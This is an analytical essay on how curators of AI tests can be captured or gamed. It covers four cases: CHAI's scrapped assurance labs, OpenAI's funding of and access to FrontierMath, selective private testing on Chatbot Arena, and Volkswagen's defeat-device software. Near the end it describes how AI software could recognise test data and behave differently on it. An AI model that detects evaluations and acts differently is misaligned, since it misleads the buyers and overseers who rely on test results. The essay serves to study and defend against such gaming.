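Outsiders rarely see how a curator deals with the companies it tests, so most evidence of capture comes from a few public disputes. The four cases involve an industry consortium, an independent research institute, a commercial leaderboard and a government emissions test. The institute and the leaderboard test general language models, but the problems they ran into could easily arise with a medical or financial test. Only Volkswagen, in the emissions case, admitted to cheating. These cases can't show how common capture is, because they leave out any capture that stayed hidden.

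### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US non-profit whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to check medical AI before hospitals bought it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The labs would test products on past patient records, which CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said would cost less than clinical trials at several hospitals. Reader (2024) reported that the head of the FDA at the time supported the plan, partly because the agency lacked the staff to police the technology on its own.

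In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still asking who the labs' main customers were, who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

Suppose a test costs $100,000 and the result is worth $5,000 to each of 100 hospitals. Together the hospitals would gain $500,000, but none would pay for the test alone, and each would rather wait for someone else's result. A vendor might pay if a good score helped it sell, but the testing lab would then depend on the companies it tested.

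Start-ups and their investors objected to the choice of testers. John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, expected major universities to host the labs. Julie Yoo of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that some of the proposed reviewers ran programmes to develop AI products, so they could be judging competitors. Anderson replied that small companies should join CHAI if they wanted a say, and Halamka promised fees on a sliding scale. Neither reply dealt with Yoo's objection, because a start-up that joined could still be examined by a competitor.

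Republican lawmakers made a similar complaint. Two federal health officials were non-voting members of CHAI's board until July 2024. Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said FDA's relationship with CHAI did not "pass the smell test". She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that the Mayo Clinic, which employed some of CHAI's leaders, had more than 200 AI deployments. According to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, late in 2024 she and three colleagues asked the Department of Health and Human Services to withdraw its support for labs that would charge fees and be made up of competing companies.

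The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson says CHAI had misjudged demand, because doctors and nurses cared more about monitoring AI after deployment than testing it before purchase. He recalled one of the country's best-resourced hospitals spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI said nothing publicly about the change until June 2025, and that month Anderson told members the labs were "not dead". CHAI then promoted a group of companies that mostly help hospitals manage their AI. One of them, BeeKeeperAI, does something close to the original plan, running vendors' heart-failure models on records from two medical schools.

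In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, attacked CHAI in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner. They wrote that large technology companies and hospital systems had built CHAI, perhaps to undercut new competitors, and that the previous administration had given it the power to regulate start-ups. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI. Anderson said the attack surprised him because the new administration had asked for its meetings with CHAI. He also said no hospital or other care provider had left.

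Some facts behind the accusation of capture are well established. Founding health systems, including Duke and Mayo, pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. Some start-ups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on undisclosed terms. These are conflicts of interest, but there is no public evidence that CHAI used a test to help a member or harm a competitor. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that CHAI had certified two labs, but the national network never opened, so there are no network results to check for bias.

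CHAI had no power to regulate, despite claims that it did. O'Neill himself stressed this to Politico, and Anderson said CHAI's work was voluntary. The critics also had their own interests, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that the labs might have tested.

The officials' attack came months after the collapse and can't have caused it, although the 2024 election may have made the labs less attractive to members. Anderson's explanation is plausible but convenient for him, and hospitals' reluctance to pay doesn't show that they had no use for the results. The case shows that a consortium can fail before it tests anything if it hasn't decided who pays and who is independent enough to do the testing. The American Heart Association has gone ahead with a smaller service of the same kind.

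Anderson now sees promise in state sandboxes, programmes that let companies try out a product under state supervision, often with relaxed rules. He had earlier backed a federal bill to create AI sandboxes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes*. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2 December 2026) reports his view that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, not policy. A month earlier, Anderson had asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said nobody knew.

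Utah is testing a system from Doctronic that helps renew prescriptions, and for now a licensed practitioner authorises every request. In April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme over safety concerns, as Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. Like the FCA's AI Live Testing, a state trial like this can reveal problems that a fixed set of cases would miss, but it doesn't let buyers compare rival products.

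### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write its hundreds of new problems. They signed confidentiality agreements and had to avoid discussing the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the test.

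In January 2025 a contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Most had believed that Epoch AI alone would use their problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. He said that OpenAI could see much of the test but had agreed verbally not to train its models on it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

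- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.
- Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result.
- It could not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It had asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

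Epoch AI gave slightly different accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Besiroglu said the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding. The later statement said it had been free to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, though it told only some of them. Both accounts can be true if Epoch AI could mention the sponsor but not name it.

A promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out adaptive overfitting, because OpenAI could still have used its copy of the test to choose between experimental versions of a model. Its competitors had no copy, so they couldn't do this. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chose between versions this way, but it did use its copy to produce the o3 score, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said at the time that he could not yet vouch for the result.

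The economist Paul Romer criticised the plan for the 50 problems in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that withholding the solutions was pointless if OpenAI had the questions, because it could hire mathematicians to solve them. That objection is fair, but his prediction that OpenAI would not let Epoch AI assess o3 independently was too pessimistic. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

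The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software, or an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used.

Later models provide a better check, because Epoch AI has compared their scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report the figures. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

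| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI's access had inflated its scores, its models should have done better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the others. They did so only in Tiers 1–3, where Epoch AI found that the gap was not statistically significant. But that gap was 10 points with a standard error of about 7.5, so the true advantage could be anything from zero to more than 20 points. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty.

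In Tier 4, Epoch AI withholds both the questions and the solutions for its 20 problems, which largely meets Romer's objection. But OpenAI's computers receive those questions during a test, as they did when Epoch AI entered them on the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work. It now discloses OpenAI's role on its web pages for the test. It has also disclosed that another AI company, xAI, paid it to evaluate a model, and said it would have published the result whatever the score. However, OpenAI has kept its exclusive access.

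Secrecy may also have hidden mistakes in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Only 12 problems had been public, so few outsiders could have found the errors earlier.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as an academic project and became a company in 2025. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. If two models have scores A and B, the first should win a vote with probability

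1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories in that period.

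A company can gain from this even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. A lead of that size means winning only 53% of votes, but it could move a model up several places.

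The gain is larger if the versions differ, because the company can choose the one that Arena visitors like best. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. The study's simulation is less convincing because the paper gives inconsistent results. In one place, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

Companies also receive visitors' questions when their models answer them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. To test whether the data help, they trained a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other material. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little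 on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned of such overfitting to the formats and subjects that are popular on the Arena.

The Arena's operators replied that the study contained factual errors and misleading claims. They said they had described private testing publicly in March 2024 and that any company could submit more models. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that nobody could use. By their own count, open models made up about 40% of the Arena's contests, which is compatible with the study's finding that 61.4% of the data went to companies with closed models.

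Part of the operators' defence is reasonable. A lucky score will fall once a released model collects new votes, as long as the Arena keeps counting them. But new votes won't correct the score of a version that a company chose or trained to suit Arena visitors, because those visitors will keep preferring it. An open invitation to test privately also favours companies that can afford to build dozens of versions.

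A separate dispute began in April 2025, when Meta advertised a high Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version, which ranked much lower. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. Meta denied training its models on test sets.

Many of the study's authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was getting few contests. Their numbers should therefore be checked, but the experiment with identical copies is simple and its result is statistically expected. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

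### Volkswagen's emissions software

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires new cars to pass an emissions test in a laboratory. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule that gives the speed for every second. Carmakers run most of these tests themselves, and the EPA repeats some of them.

Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, it reduced them, and the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The test procedure was public, so Volkswagen could do this without bribing anyone or stealing a secret.

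A non-profit research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road in 2013. Engineers fitted the cars with portable equipment and drove them through cities, on motorways and in the hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California government laboratory.

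Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software, but California's regulators found that emissions were still too high. The regulators began varying the laboratory test and joined the EPA in refusing to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

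The head of Volkswagen's US business told Congress that a few engineers were responsible and that Volkswagen had not made the decision as a company. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, it accepted that supervisors had also been involved and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. In Europe the company argued that its software was legal, but the European Union's highest court ruled in 2020 that software of this kind was illegal.

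The Volkswagen case is the clearest of the four because the company confessed. It is a case of gaming rather than capture, since EPA and California's regulators pursued Volkswagen once they had the evidence. Their mistake was to rely for so long on a test that a car could detect. They had been warned in 1998, when makers of truck engines settled with the US government over engines that polluted more on the highway than in the test. EPA responded by measuring truck emissions on the road, but did much less road testing of cars.

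A week after Volkswagen's admission became public, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions. The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017. A curator of AI test data should also make its test hard to recognise. For example, if a medical curator removes patients' names from its scans and leaves the same blank fields in every file, software could detect the blanks and spend more computing time on those scans. Filling the fields with realistic invented details would make the test scans harder to detect.

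### Four shared weaknesses

| | CHAI | FrontierMath | Chatbot Arena | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed money | Terms of revenue sharing with start-ups | OpenAI's funding, until December 2024 | Not part of the study's complaint | None |
| Unequal access | Feared, because competitors might run the labs | Only OpenAI had a copy | Some companies had more private tests and data | None |
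| Predictable test | No test took place | OpenAI had most of the questions | New questions resembled old ones | Every second of the schedule was public |
| No second tester | The network never opened | Outsiders couldn't rerun the private problems | Outsiders couldn't see private scores | Hardly anyone measured cars on the road |

Undisclosed funding is the easiest of these problems to fix, but disclosure doesn't fix the others. OpenAI kept its exclusive copy of FrontierMath after its funding of the benchmark became public. A test can also favour one product even when nobody pays the curator. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that can each solve half of all possible tasks. If the curator uses only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will score 100% and the second zero. A hospital could create a similar bias by accident if it built a test from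 cancers that its current software missed, because those seemed the most useful cases. The current software would then score zero, and almost any competitor would look better.

A second tester could use different cases to catch an AI product that works only on its vendor's test. Road measurements similarly revealed Volkswagen's excess emissions, which the standard test had missed. Measuring three cars was enough because the excess was so large. A small university study could likewise expose such an AI product.

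The second tester also needs access to the product. West Virginia University could obtain a Volkswagen without asking the company, but a university that wants to test an AI that reads medical scans usually needs a licence from the vendor, which can refuse the licence or forbid publication of the results. Hospitals and banks could solve this by buying AI products only under contracts that let them choose an outside tester and publish the results.
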